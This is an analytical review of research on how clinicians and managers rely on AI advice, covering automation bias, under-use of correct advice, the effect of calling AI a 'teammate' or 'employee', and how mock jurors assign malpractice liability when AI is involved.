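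The result may not be specific to AI. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, who were not explicitly told that the classification was AI-based. Neither experiment with physicians included a classification by a human expert, so a trusted colleague's labels might have misled the physicians just as much.

### How many errors would have happened anyway

A physician can give the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without having followed it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is unusually helpful here because it measured how often physicians matched suggestions they couldn't see. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but they were shown on the screen in 140 and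 hidden from the physicians in the other 120.

When physicians could see a wrong AI suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). They also matched 19 of the 47 wrong suggestions they couldn't see (40.4%), so a match doesn't by itself show that the AI misled them. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .09). After adjustment it was 17 percentage points (95% CI, −2.7 to 36.8), so the data are compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal of it.

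The published counts also imply that physicians matched 82% of the AI's correct suggestions when they could see them and 64% when they couldn't. Showing the suggestions raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when the AI was right and 16 when it was wrong. These comparisons are rough, but they give little sign that physicians could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

The 40.4% is also a sign that the AI's errors overlapped with the physicians', as in the worked example. The AI's only information was the conversation between physician and patient. Many diagnoses could have fitted each patient's symptoms, so the two would rarely have reached the same wrong answer if their errors had been independent. Agreement with such an AI should reassure a doctor less than its accuracy suggests, because they often get the same cases wrong.

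### When clinicians turn down good advice

Other studies have found that clinicians hardly use AI advice at all. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After rating each lesion, the dermatologists saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was right about 19 of the 24 lesions.

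Using AI raised the dermatologists' accuracy from 64% to 65%. Copying the AI every time would have given them 79%. The average weight of advice was about 0.1 for both right and wrong advice, though slightly higher for right advice.

| Starting position | Cases | What the dermatologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | Corrected 139 (relative AI reliance of 10%) |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | Kept 487 correct answers (relative self-reliance of 86%) |

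Someone who ignored the AI completely would have scored 100% on the second row, so a high score there does not by itself show good judgement. The dermatologists gave up 14% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong and corrected only 10% of their wrong answers when it was right. They seem to have been reluctant to change their answers and to have had little ability to tell when they should.

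The scoring understates how far the dermatologists moved toward the AI's advice. Küper and colleagues counted an answer about a malignant lesion as correct only if it was above 60. A dermatologist who started at 30, saw the AI's answer of 83 and moved to 50 was still marked wrong, despite having moved more than a third of the way toward the advice.

Two other projects reached similar conclusions. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, report simulations in which over 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. AI advice raised average accuracy by 2 percentage points. Appropriate reliance was well below 50%, and participants' failure to use good advice was a bigger problem than their acceptance of bad advice. Campagner and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and found that those reading MRI scans were especially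 inclined to stick to their first answers. The two projects share authors and cover similar kinds of images, so they may also share data and may not be independent confirmations.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

These results are compatible with the other experiments, in which wrong advice did harm. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study became about 7 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong and only 3 points more accurate when it was right. The AI was right far more often, so overall accuracy rose by about 1 point. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study likewise gave the AI too little weight in general, but it still misled them in some cases.

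When clinicians see the advice probably matters as well. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and people may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to. In the simulated consultations, the AI's suggestions could influence which questions a physician asked. But making clinicians decide first does not necessarily prevent over-reliance. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds with an AI that gradually became less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. An AI that is given the physician's opinion may also just repeat it.

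Most of these studies never measured whether participants saw the AI as a tool or as an adviser, so they don't establish that reluctant clinicians saw it as a mere tool or that those it misled saw it as an adviser. Küper and colleagues measured trust and found that dermatologists who trusted the AI more followed more of both its good and its bad advice. Vinas and colleagues asked physicians how reliable the study's AI seemed and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer predicted how often physicians treated patients. Both questions are about how good AI is, so the answers don't show whether physicians saw it as a tool or an adviser.

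### Does trust collapse after a visible error?

In the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. If clinicians expect machines to be nearly perfect, one obvious error should likewise make them less willing to use AI.

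Clinicians in these studies often under-relied on AI, but this doesn't seem to be a reaction to its errors. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists learned which of the AI's answers were wrong only after they had assessed all 24 lesions. They may have suspected mistakes earlier, but nobody confirmed them. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less, possibly because they were confident in their own judgment. Calling this aversion to algorithms would also require evidence that the same dermatologists would have changed their assessments more on a colleague's advice, which the experiment didn't test.

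Agarwal and colleagues compare their radiologists' neglect of AI with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. The two are only partly alike, because Agarwal and colleagues' equation describes how much weight radiologists gave AI in general, not how their trust changed after a particular mistake.

The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw outcomes as they went along, and their trust did not collapse. After 60 patients, those in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5. But this was a weak test of their trust, because no single patient proved the AI wrong. A patient the AI labelled "hardly sensitive" could still recover, so a physician could discover the error only by comparing recovery rates across many patients.

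Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiments found a hint of such a reaction in physicians' ratings, but not in their diagnoses. The clinical evidence so far suggests that errors may lower clinicians' opinion of an AI, but none of these studies shows them abandoning it after seeing it fail.

A collapse in trust may also be rare in practice because few errors are visible when they happen. If a GP dismisses a man's symptoms because the software found nothing, his cancer may not be discovered for years, and by then she may not connect the missed diagnosis with the software. She is more likely to lose faith over a mistake she can see at once, such as a chatbot's answer that includes a result for a test nobody ordered.

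## What happens when AI is presented as a teammate

Some employers now introduce AI to their staff as a "teammate" or an "employee", occasionally with a name and a line manager. The X-ray experiments varied whether the same advice seemed to come from AI or from a person, so they can't show the effect of calling AI a teammate. To test that, researchers have to identify the AI as AI every time and change only the role they give it. Two recent projects did this with managers and students rather than clinicians, so their results can only suggest how doctors would respond.

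### An employee called ALEX-3

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow chart. Even in the organisations that listed AI agents, 76% of managers said their employer described AI as a tool, while 51% said it described AI as a teammate, so at least a quarter reported both.

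About a week later, 857 of the managers completed an experiment, and the researchers analysed the results of the 813 who passed an attention check. The managers had 20 minutes to find errors that the researchers had planted in five documents. HR managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, with one of three introductions. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents using an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from an employee who reported to them, either an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

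The researchers scored each review with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of planted errors that the manager flagged, and precision is the share of her flags that were real errors. A manager who flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so she doesn't get a high score.

Among the 713 managers who submitted a review, the AI employee label made no detectable difference to scores overall. The average score was 0.48 with the tool label, and the AI employee label lowered it by an estimated 0.003. Scores fell only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts. The table shows those managers' average scores with the tool label, and the same averages with the estimated effect of the AI employee label added.

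| Managers with AI on their organisation's chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors caught (recall) | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

### Where the 18% comes from

The experiment's best-known result is that managers caught 18% fewer errors. According to the researchers' draft, the comparison was with an AI tool that generates documents. *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), from BCG, the consulting firm where three of the four researchers work, gives the figure but not the comparison. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, says the comparison was with a chatbot, but according to the draft, nobody in the experiment read about one.

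The March 2026 draft gives a 16% fall in F1. Its figures for recall, the share of errors caught, imply a 19% fall, with managers catching 37 of every 100 errors before and about 30 after. The 18% therefore probably refers to recall, perhaps in a different version of the analysis.

Both accounts also leave out that the fall occurred only where AI was on the organisation chart, so the 18% figure can't be true of managers in general. Judging by the margins of error in the draft, an overall fall of more than about 10% in errors caught is unlikely. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) correctly reports that the stated source generally made little difference.

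The result for the smaller group is also uncertain. The label changed F1 by 0.084 more among managers with AI on the chart than among the rest, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. If these managers were as common in the experiment as in the survey, only about 55 of them reviewed documents under each label.

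Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned the labels, but they could not randomly assign managers to employers. Managers whose employers listed AI on the organizational chart tended to work for larger companies, hold less senior posts and use AI more often. The researchers checked whether daily AI use, company size or working in the technology industry explained the pattern, and none did. Some other feature of these workplaces, such as a habit of delegating, might still explain it.

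The introductions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while those in the teammate group read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers may have checked the tool's work more closely because it was new. Alex had also been there for six months, and managers didn't check his work less than the tool's, which counts against this explanation. But people expect machines to be consistent, so six months without trouble may reassure them more about software than about a person.

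### Neither a tool nor a colleague

Among managers with AI on the chart, scores were lower for ALEX-3's documents than for the tool's, but if anything slightly higher for Alex's. The difference between ALEX-3 and Alex suggests that calling an AI an employee did not make these managers treat it as a human colleague. They seem to have applied neither the habits they use with software nor those they use with staff.

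Wiles's explanation in The Star is that managers assume they are responsible for the mistakes of people they supervise, and feel much the same about documents they produce with a tool. When an AI employee makes a mistake, they can blame the technical team or the executives who wanted AI employees. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve, after which "you might be convinced that Steve made a mistake". The shift in responsibility in the table fits her explanation, but that shift is less certain than the fall in errors caught.

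Managers with AI on the chart were also more willing to ask for another reviewer when ALEX-3 had supposedly done the work. Asking was usually the right decision, though HRD presents it as passing the job on to someone else. Managers gained tickets for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more, and on average they caught only about 30%. Their decisions about whether to ask matched their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often under the AI employee label than under the tool label.

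This makes the result less alarming for medicine than it sounds in the headlines. A doctor who skims an AI's draft and then asks a colleague to read it may do less harm than one who skims it and signs it. But the review takes up the time of the colleague, who may assume the doctor has already read the draft carefully.

Managers' accounts of their own checking were unreliable. In the survey, 66% of managers with AI on their organization chart said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of the others. Yet this group caught fewer errors when the work came from an AI employee.

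### Does the word "teammate" make people more willing to use AI?

Wiles and colleagues measured how carefully people checked the AI's work. Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, asked whether the AI's role affects how willing people are to accept it. They distinguish the role an organisation gives an AI from the role its staff believe it has. They recruited no clinicians for their three studies, which were a survey of employees from many industries and two experiments with undergraduates.

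The survey covered 751 US employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Those who saw their AI more as a teammate also credited it with more agency (planning and acting) and more experience (feeling and awareness). People who credited it with more agency found it more useful and easier to use, and those who credited it with more experience were more likely to trust it as they would someone who cared about them. These are correlations, and they may arise because employees who like their AI rate it highly on everything.

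In one experiment, 485 students imagined that either a person or an AI was joining their team as a "teammate" or as "support". The label didn't change how much agency they saw in the person. They rated the AI's agency at 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called support, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .062). The label had no clear effect on how much experience they thought the AI had.

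The other experiment used only an AI and compared "teammate" with "tool", a stronger contrast. The 505 students saw more agency and more experience in the AI when it was presented as a teammate. The researchers then used mediation analysis to split the label's effect on acceptance into two parts. One part is the effect that runs through perceived agency, which they calculated by multiplying the label's effect on perceived agency by the change in acceptance that goes with each extra point of agency. The other part is the effect that remains when perceived agency and experience are held constant.

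| Effect of "teammate" instead of "tool" | Through agency | Remaining effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Expected ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact with the AI | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

Either column is misleading on its own, because the first suggests that the teammate label helps and the second suggests that it backfires. The sums suggest that the label didn't make students keener to use the AI and may have put them off slightly, though the sums leave out any effect the label had through experience. For two of the three measures, the overall difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

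The evidence for the positive effect is also weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned the labels, but not how much agency students saw in the AI. They can therefore show that the label caused students to see more agency, but not that seeing more agency made students more accepting. *What's in a Name?* suggests that the negative effect may occur because the word "teammate" makes people feel threatened or worried about their jobs, but the experiment didn't test this.

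Labels may also have less effect in a real workplace, where some staff won't have read the announcement. The researchers dropped 45% of the students from one experiment and 47% from the other, mostly for failing questions about the scenario or tests of attention, and a hospital can't filter its staff this way. The students also never saw any work by the AI, so the experiments can't show whether a teammate label would make them better or worse at spotting its mistakes.

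### Social loafing

People often put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Someone who expects a partner to catch what she misses has less reason to look carefully, and even less if nobody can tell who made a mistake.

Loafing could affect any task that two people check for safety. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Suppose each misses 20% of cancers when working carefully, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If each relaxes because she knows the other is checking, and now misses 30%, the pair misses 9%. That is more than double, but still much less than the 20% that one careful radiologist would miss. If software that misses 20% replaces one of them, and the remaining radiologist relaxes, the pair misses 6%, or more if they tend to miss the same cancers.

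Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) looked for social loafing in people who worked with a robot. Participants searched circuit boards for manufacturing defects, either alone or on boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and those who worked with the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked over almost the whole of each board and said they had tried hard, so those who worked with the robot may have been looking without paying full attention.

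The result resembles social loafing, but automation bias could also produce it. The robot's marks might have distracted people from the rest of the board, or its good record might have led them to expect that nothing was left to find. Either could happen even if no one thought of the robot as a partner. To distinguish social loafing from automation bias, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same marked boards, then tell half the participants that the marks came from an inspection machine and the other half that they came from a teammate.

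People also have a reason to stop checking a system when it rarely fails. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. If software misses one abnormality in every 1,000 scans, a radiologist who rereads all 1,000 will catch one at most. She might reasonably feel her time is better spent elsewhere, whatever the hospital calls the software.

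Social loafing alone doesn't explain the ALEX-3 result. If managers had relaxed only because someone else had done part of the work, they should have relaxed with Alex too. Wiles's explanation requires that managers expect to answer for a human subordinate's mistakes but not for an AI employee's.

### The case for a teammate

Clinicians can dismiss correct AI advice as well as accept advice carelessly. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment corrected only 10% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, so a teammate label could have helped if it made them more willing to listen, even without improving their judgement.

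Suppose a label had led those dermatologists to adopt the AI's answer in an extra 10% of the cases where they disagreed with it, regardless of who was right. They would have corrected about 138 more wrong answers and given up about 57 more right ones, raising their accuracy by around 1.5 percentage points. The same label would lower their accuracy if the AI were usually wrong when it disagreed with them.

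However, the experiments give little sign that calling AI a teammate or an employee makes people more willing to use it. The students didn't become keener to use an AI teammate, and Wiles and colleagues found that the employee label didn't increase managers' wish to adopt AI. About 90% of the managers wanted to adopt it regardless of the label, though, so there was little room for an increase. A group as reluctant as the dermatologists would provide a better test.

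Giving AI a friendly role may also emphasize the wrong quality, since people who work with AI seem to care more about its competence than its warmth. According to Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, they tend to value likability most in human colleagues. A hospital might therefore do better to show doctors how accurate the software is than to call it a colleague. However, the dermatologists knew how accurate their software was and still made little use of it.

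Another argument for the label is that people question a teammate and point out its mistakes. Wiles and colleagues asked managers whether they would give feedback or coaching to improve the drafts. With the tool label, 84% said they would. The human label raised this by about 8 percentage points. The AI employee label raised it by about 3, which could easily be chance, so it didn't clearly make managers more willing to help improve the drafts. However, coaching isn't the same as asking for reasons during a task, and a chatbot that can reply may lead to more discussion than a finished budget does.

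Shared goals are perhaps the best argument for treating AI as part of a team. In the desert experiment by Nass and colleagues, students cooperated more with a computer when they expected to be evaluated jointly with it, but the team name alone had no detectable effect. In the ALEX-3 experiment, the label also mattered only where an organisation had already given AI agents a formal place. The arrangements seem to have mattered more than the label in both cases. But neither experiment shows that making AI part of a team improves decisions, and the managers in ALEX-3 caught fewer errors.

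The closest medical equivalent to the managers' task is checking a document that AI has drafted. Suppose a GP's practice gives its AI system a name, puts it on the staff list and has it write her referral letters. The managers' results suggest that she might read those letters less carefully than if she thought of them as her own, written with software. But she might be more careful than the managers were, because she signs the letters and a wrong drug dose could harm her patient.

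Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every AI agent a human owner who is accountable for its work, and setting minimum standards for checking important documents. They didn't test whether either measure would make managers read ALEX-3's drafts more carefully.

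## Who is blamed when AI-assisted care goes wrong

Suppose the GP signs a referral letter that her AI system drafted, and a wrong drug dose in the letter harms her patient. She might blame herself, the software or the company that makes it. The patient might disagree, and so might a jury if he sues. The law also limits whom he can claim money from, regardless of whom he or the GP blames.

Whether a GP thinks of AI as a tool or an adviser could affect how she divides the blame for a mistake. People usually hold the user of a tool responsible for how she uses it, whereas a urologist who gives her bad advice shares the blame for what follows.

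### Asking a specialist for cover

Doctors have guidelines, reference works and databases, yet still rely heavily on specialists. *In AI we trust?*, by the internist Peterson, gives several reasons. A trainee may know what to do but want reassurance. A hospital doctor with 30 patients may not have time to work through every problem. Some hospitals require a specialist's opinion for certain conditions, such as a bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*. And some doctors who are already giving the right treatment ask for a specialist's "blessing" so that the specialist shares the responsibility.

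A consultation of this last kind protects the doctor, even if it doesn't change the treatment. Peterson argues that AI can't offer this protection. AI companies use disclaimers and terms of use to distance themselves from what their systems produce. The systems aren't conscious, so in his view they are no more responsible for a bad outcome than Microsoft Word is for a bad grade.

This argument is about who can bear responsibility, but doctors may still feel that an AI has taken some of it. Peterson accepts that blaming an object may be as easy as blaming a person, and some of the managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work shifted responsibility from themselves to the AI. If clinicians do the same, a GP could feel less responsible for a letter even though nobody else has become more responsible for it. When she consults a urologist instead, some of the responsibility passes to a person who has his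 own reasons to be careful.

### What clinicians expect

Radiologists disagree about who should answer for an AI's mistakes. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for a harmful outcome, while 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. These answers don't directly conflict, because the first sounds like a prediction and the second like a preference. Both fit the view that AI is a tool, since the user and the manufacturer are the obvious parties to blame when equipment fails.

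In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), a paper about AI that explains its output, physicians thought their own clinical judgement was still the best way to protect their patients and themselves. But they worried that they or their colleagues might default to the AI's decision in a busy hospital. They also expected AI to change how they document their work and tell others about possible errors.

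Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the patient's images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and the patient turns out to have cancer, the record will show that the software found it. Many radiologists already worry about being sued. In a survey of breast-imaging specialists that the article cites, this fear was the third most common source of stress and affected more than half of respondents.

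According to Healthcare in Europe, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin warn that society may expect physicians to know when to trust AI and when to override it. They consider this expectation unrealistic and think it could lead to burnout and more errors. The experiments with wrong advice support the view that it is unrealistic, since physicians often accepted bad suggestions almost as readily as good ones.

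### What the law recognises

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor breached a duty of care owed to the patient and that the breach caused injury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that the two countries differ in who judges the breach. In the US, each side hires its own medical experts, and a lay jury usually decides whom to believe. German courts appoint independent experts, whose opinions are often decisive. In both countries, the standard is now roughly what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances.

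According to *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Canadian courts also compare the doctor with a reasonable physician in a similar position. The article describes AI as operating largely as a clinical tool, but one of its examples fits that description less well. A doctor can't tell from a scan alone whether a lung nodule is cancer, but AI trained on nodules with confirmed diagnoses can estimate the risk. If she can't check that estimate by looking at the scan, she depends on the AI much as a GP depends on a urologist.

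A patient cannot sue the AI itself and has to claim against the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, which discusses Romania and the European Union, separates a radiologist's liability for her own fault from liability for defects in medical equipment. An older article on the UK and Ireland, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for AI in healthcare.

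The law can treat a chatbot as a product while a GP treats it as an adviser, which may leave her with less protection than she expects. Suppose a company states that its chatbot misses 10% of cancers, and it misses a patient's cancer. He may struggle to prove that the chatbot was defective, because it performed as stated. He may find it easier to argue that the GP was careless. She can reply that the chatbot gave the same answer she did, but that helps only if a reasonable doctor would have relied on it.

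### Following or rejecting a chemotherapy recommendation

Legal scholars had warned that doctors would risk liability by following AI advice that departed from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this warning on 2,000 US adults, who stood in for jurors. Each participant read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely used an approved AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg), and the physician accepted or rejected it. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability.

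Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and physicians from four German academic hospitals. The physicians represented the experts German courts appoint. In the scenarios, a physician who rejected one dose gave the other, so the table groups average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
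|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against AI advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual, as AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, against AI advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published article gives the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

In the first experiment, giving the dose that the AI recommended raised participants' ratings of the physician by 1.22 points, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose raised them by 0.68 points. Following the AI therefore mattered more to participants than following standard practice. They judged the physician most harshly when she did neither.

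Among US adults in 2023, the same two gaps were 0.42 and 0.29 points. Tacconelli and colleagues describe this as a replication, and the four ratings came in the same order, but following the AI made only about a third as much difference to the ratings as before. Tobia and colleagues had instead predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common and people came to see following it as normal practice. However, the two experiments worded the question differently, and the second asked participants to imagine that they were deciding a lawsuit, so the smaller effect may not reflect a change in attitudes to AI.

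The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople. They also thought accepting the AI's unusual dose was as reasonable as accepting its standard one. If court-appointed experts agree, a German doctor who follows unusual AI advice may face less legal risk than legal scholars predicted. But only 248 physicians took part, about 60 for each version, and all judged the same cancer case.

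Participants rated the physicians but did not reach verdicts. All but one of the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so most of the physicians who had harmed their patients still came across as fairly reasonable. Hindsight may also have affected the ratings, because participants knew that the treatment had done harm. A physician who rejected the AI's dose therefore seemed to have rejected the right one.

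### Missing a bleed that AI had flagged

In 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues presented mock jurors with a different kind of mistake. A radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and the patient sued. Depending on the version, the radiologist had no AI, an AI that also missed the abnormality, or an AI that flagged it. The table combines figures from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

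| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | About 65% |
| Missed it too | 50% | About 65% |
| Missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| Flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Jurors were much harder on a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, its agreement gave her no clear protection compared with having no AI, although a specialist's approval is supposed to provide that protection. The AI's agreement seemed to help only when jurors also learned about its errors, perhaps because they then realised that an AI can get such a case wrong too.

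Because the chemotherapy experiments had no version without AI, they could not show whether jurors judged clinicians more leniently for following the AI's advice or more harshly for rejecting it. The radiology results suggest that jurors were harsher on clinicians who rejected it, although they may judge a treatment decision differently from a missed finding.

Neither project shows whether jurors see AI as a tool or an adviser, because neither included a version in which the same warning came from a human colleague or an ordinary test.

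In a follow-up, 282 people read about the same brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist concluded there was no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, and suffered irreversible brain damage. Some participants read a version in which the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's output. The others read a version in which she looked once without the AI and again with it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient in the first version and 74 of 140 (53%) in the second.

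The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, but in the second she had two chances to avoid it. Even so, the share of jurors who blamed her in the second version was about the same as for the radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. Jurors may have given her credit for forming her own opinion first, or for taking a second look. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a radiologist who looks twice but sees the AI's flag both times.

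A procedure that protects doctors in court may not help patients much. In the heart-sound experiment, deciding first didn't make physicians more accurate, so a hospital that adopted double reading to reduce its legal risk would still need to check whether its radiologists missed fewer bleeds.

### What patients think of doctors who consult AI

Most mistakes never reach a jury, but patients still form opinions of doctors who use AI. Shaffer and colleagues reported in 2013 that people thought less of a physician who used a computerised diagnostic aid. By contrast, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) cite research in which asking another person for advice sometimes made the person who asked seem more competent. Perhaps people think a good doctor shouldn't need a machine's help but would sensibly ask a colleague.

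The reaction may also depend on whether the AI agrees with the doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Penn State and other universities offered 135 US adults a short online therapy session with "Dr Alex". Dr Alex discussed the stresses of their daily lives, recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, and then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

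When CareBot agreed, participants found the recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought Dr Alex was lazier. The increase in uncertainty was especially large among people who believed machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

Dr Alex was also a chatbot, because the researchers couldn't get human doctors to treat every participant the same way. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr Alex human-like, so they might be stronger with a real doctor. But people who know they are talking to a physician also know that she has trained for years and can lose her licence, so they may be slower to call her lazy. The sessions also had low stakes.

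Cheng Chen, who led the research, suggests that a doctor could tell a patient that one of her tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring. The patient might then see a reason for further checks rather than a disagreement between two experts. The experiment didn't test this wording. It would be a useful test of labels because the doctor would call the AI a tool for the patient's benefit while possibly treating it as an adviser herself.

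Kim and colleagues looked at how the AI became involved. They asked 166 adults to imagine being the patient in a video of an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. Some saw a technician who checked his work against a reference book, some saw one who asked an AI to check it, and others saw one whose work an AI monitored automatically. The technician made two mistakes in half of the videos and none in the others, but always finished with a good scan.

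Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 on average when the AI monitored him automatically, 4.99 when he asked for its help and 4.61 when he used the book. The last two ratings did not differ reliably, so asking an AI for help didn't make him look less competent than using the book. Patients may see automatic monitoring as part of a well-run clinic, whereas a request for help could suggest that the technician is unsure.

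The technician's mistakes lowered people's opinion of him even though he corrected them all. The mistakes had no detectable effect on trust in the AI, which is unsurprising because the AI never made any. No participant saw an AI mislead a technician, so the experiment can't show whom patients would blame if one did.

### Does fear of blame change decisions?

The mock-juror results give a radiologist a reason to follow a flag she thinks is wrong. Suppose she sees 1,000 brain scans that the AI has flagged but that look normal to her, and 20 of them do show a bleed. If she trusts her own reading every time, she misses all 20. If all 20 patients sued, a typical juror would side against her in about 15 cases, compared with about 11 if the hospital had no AI. Following every flag would prevent these misses, but 980 patients would have follow-up they didn't need.

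A missed bleed can be catastrophic, so following the AI's flags might still be the right choice, but the legal penalty pushes the doctor to follow them even when it isn't. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, while everyone who pays for healthcare shares the cost. A false alarm could also delay urgent treatment. The mock-juror experiments didn't include a patient harmed by a false alarm, so they may overstate how safe it is for a doctor to go along with the AI.

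A clinician who expects blame for following a wrong AI has the opposite incentive, to ignore it. The chemotherapy experiments suggest this fear may be exaggerated, since participants judged physicians who accepted unusual advice no more harshly than those who rejected it. But doctors act on what they expect jurors to think, and few will have read these experiments. Fear of lawsuits probably doesn't explain why the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment made so little use of good advice, because nobody could sue them over an online exercise.

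Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, came close to measuring defensive reliance. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the researchers presented the same made-up results as the output of an AI program, including eight false alarms and four missed cancers. Before one of these sessions, they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay on file, and before another that the results would be deleted.

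| | No AI | AI results deleted | AI results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded follow-up after a false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| No follow-up for a cancer the AI missed | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Wrong AI results caused most of the harm to radiologists' accuracy, whether or not those results were kept on record. Radiologists also followed the AI's false alarms slightly more often when they thought its results would be kept (P = .03). The difference for missed cancers was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. The researchers assume that doctors feel safer agreeing with an AI when its results are on record.

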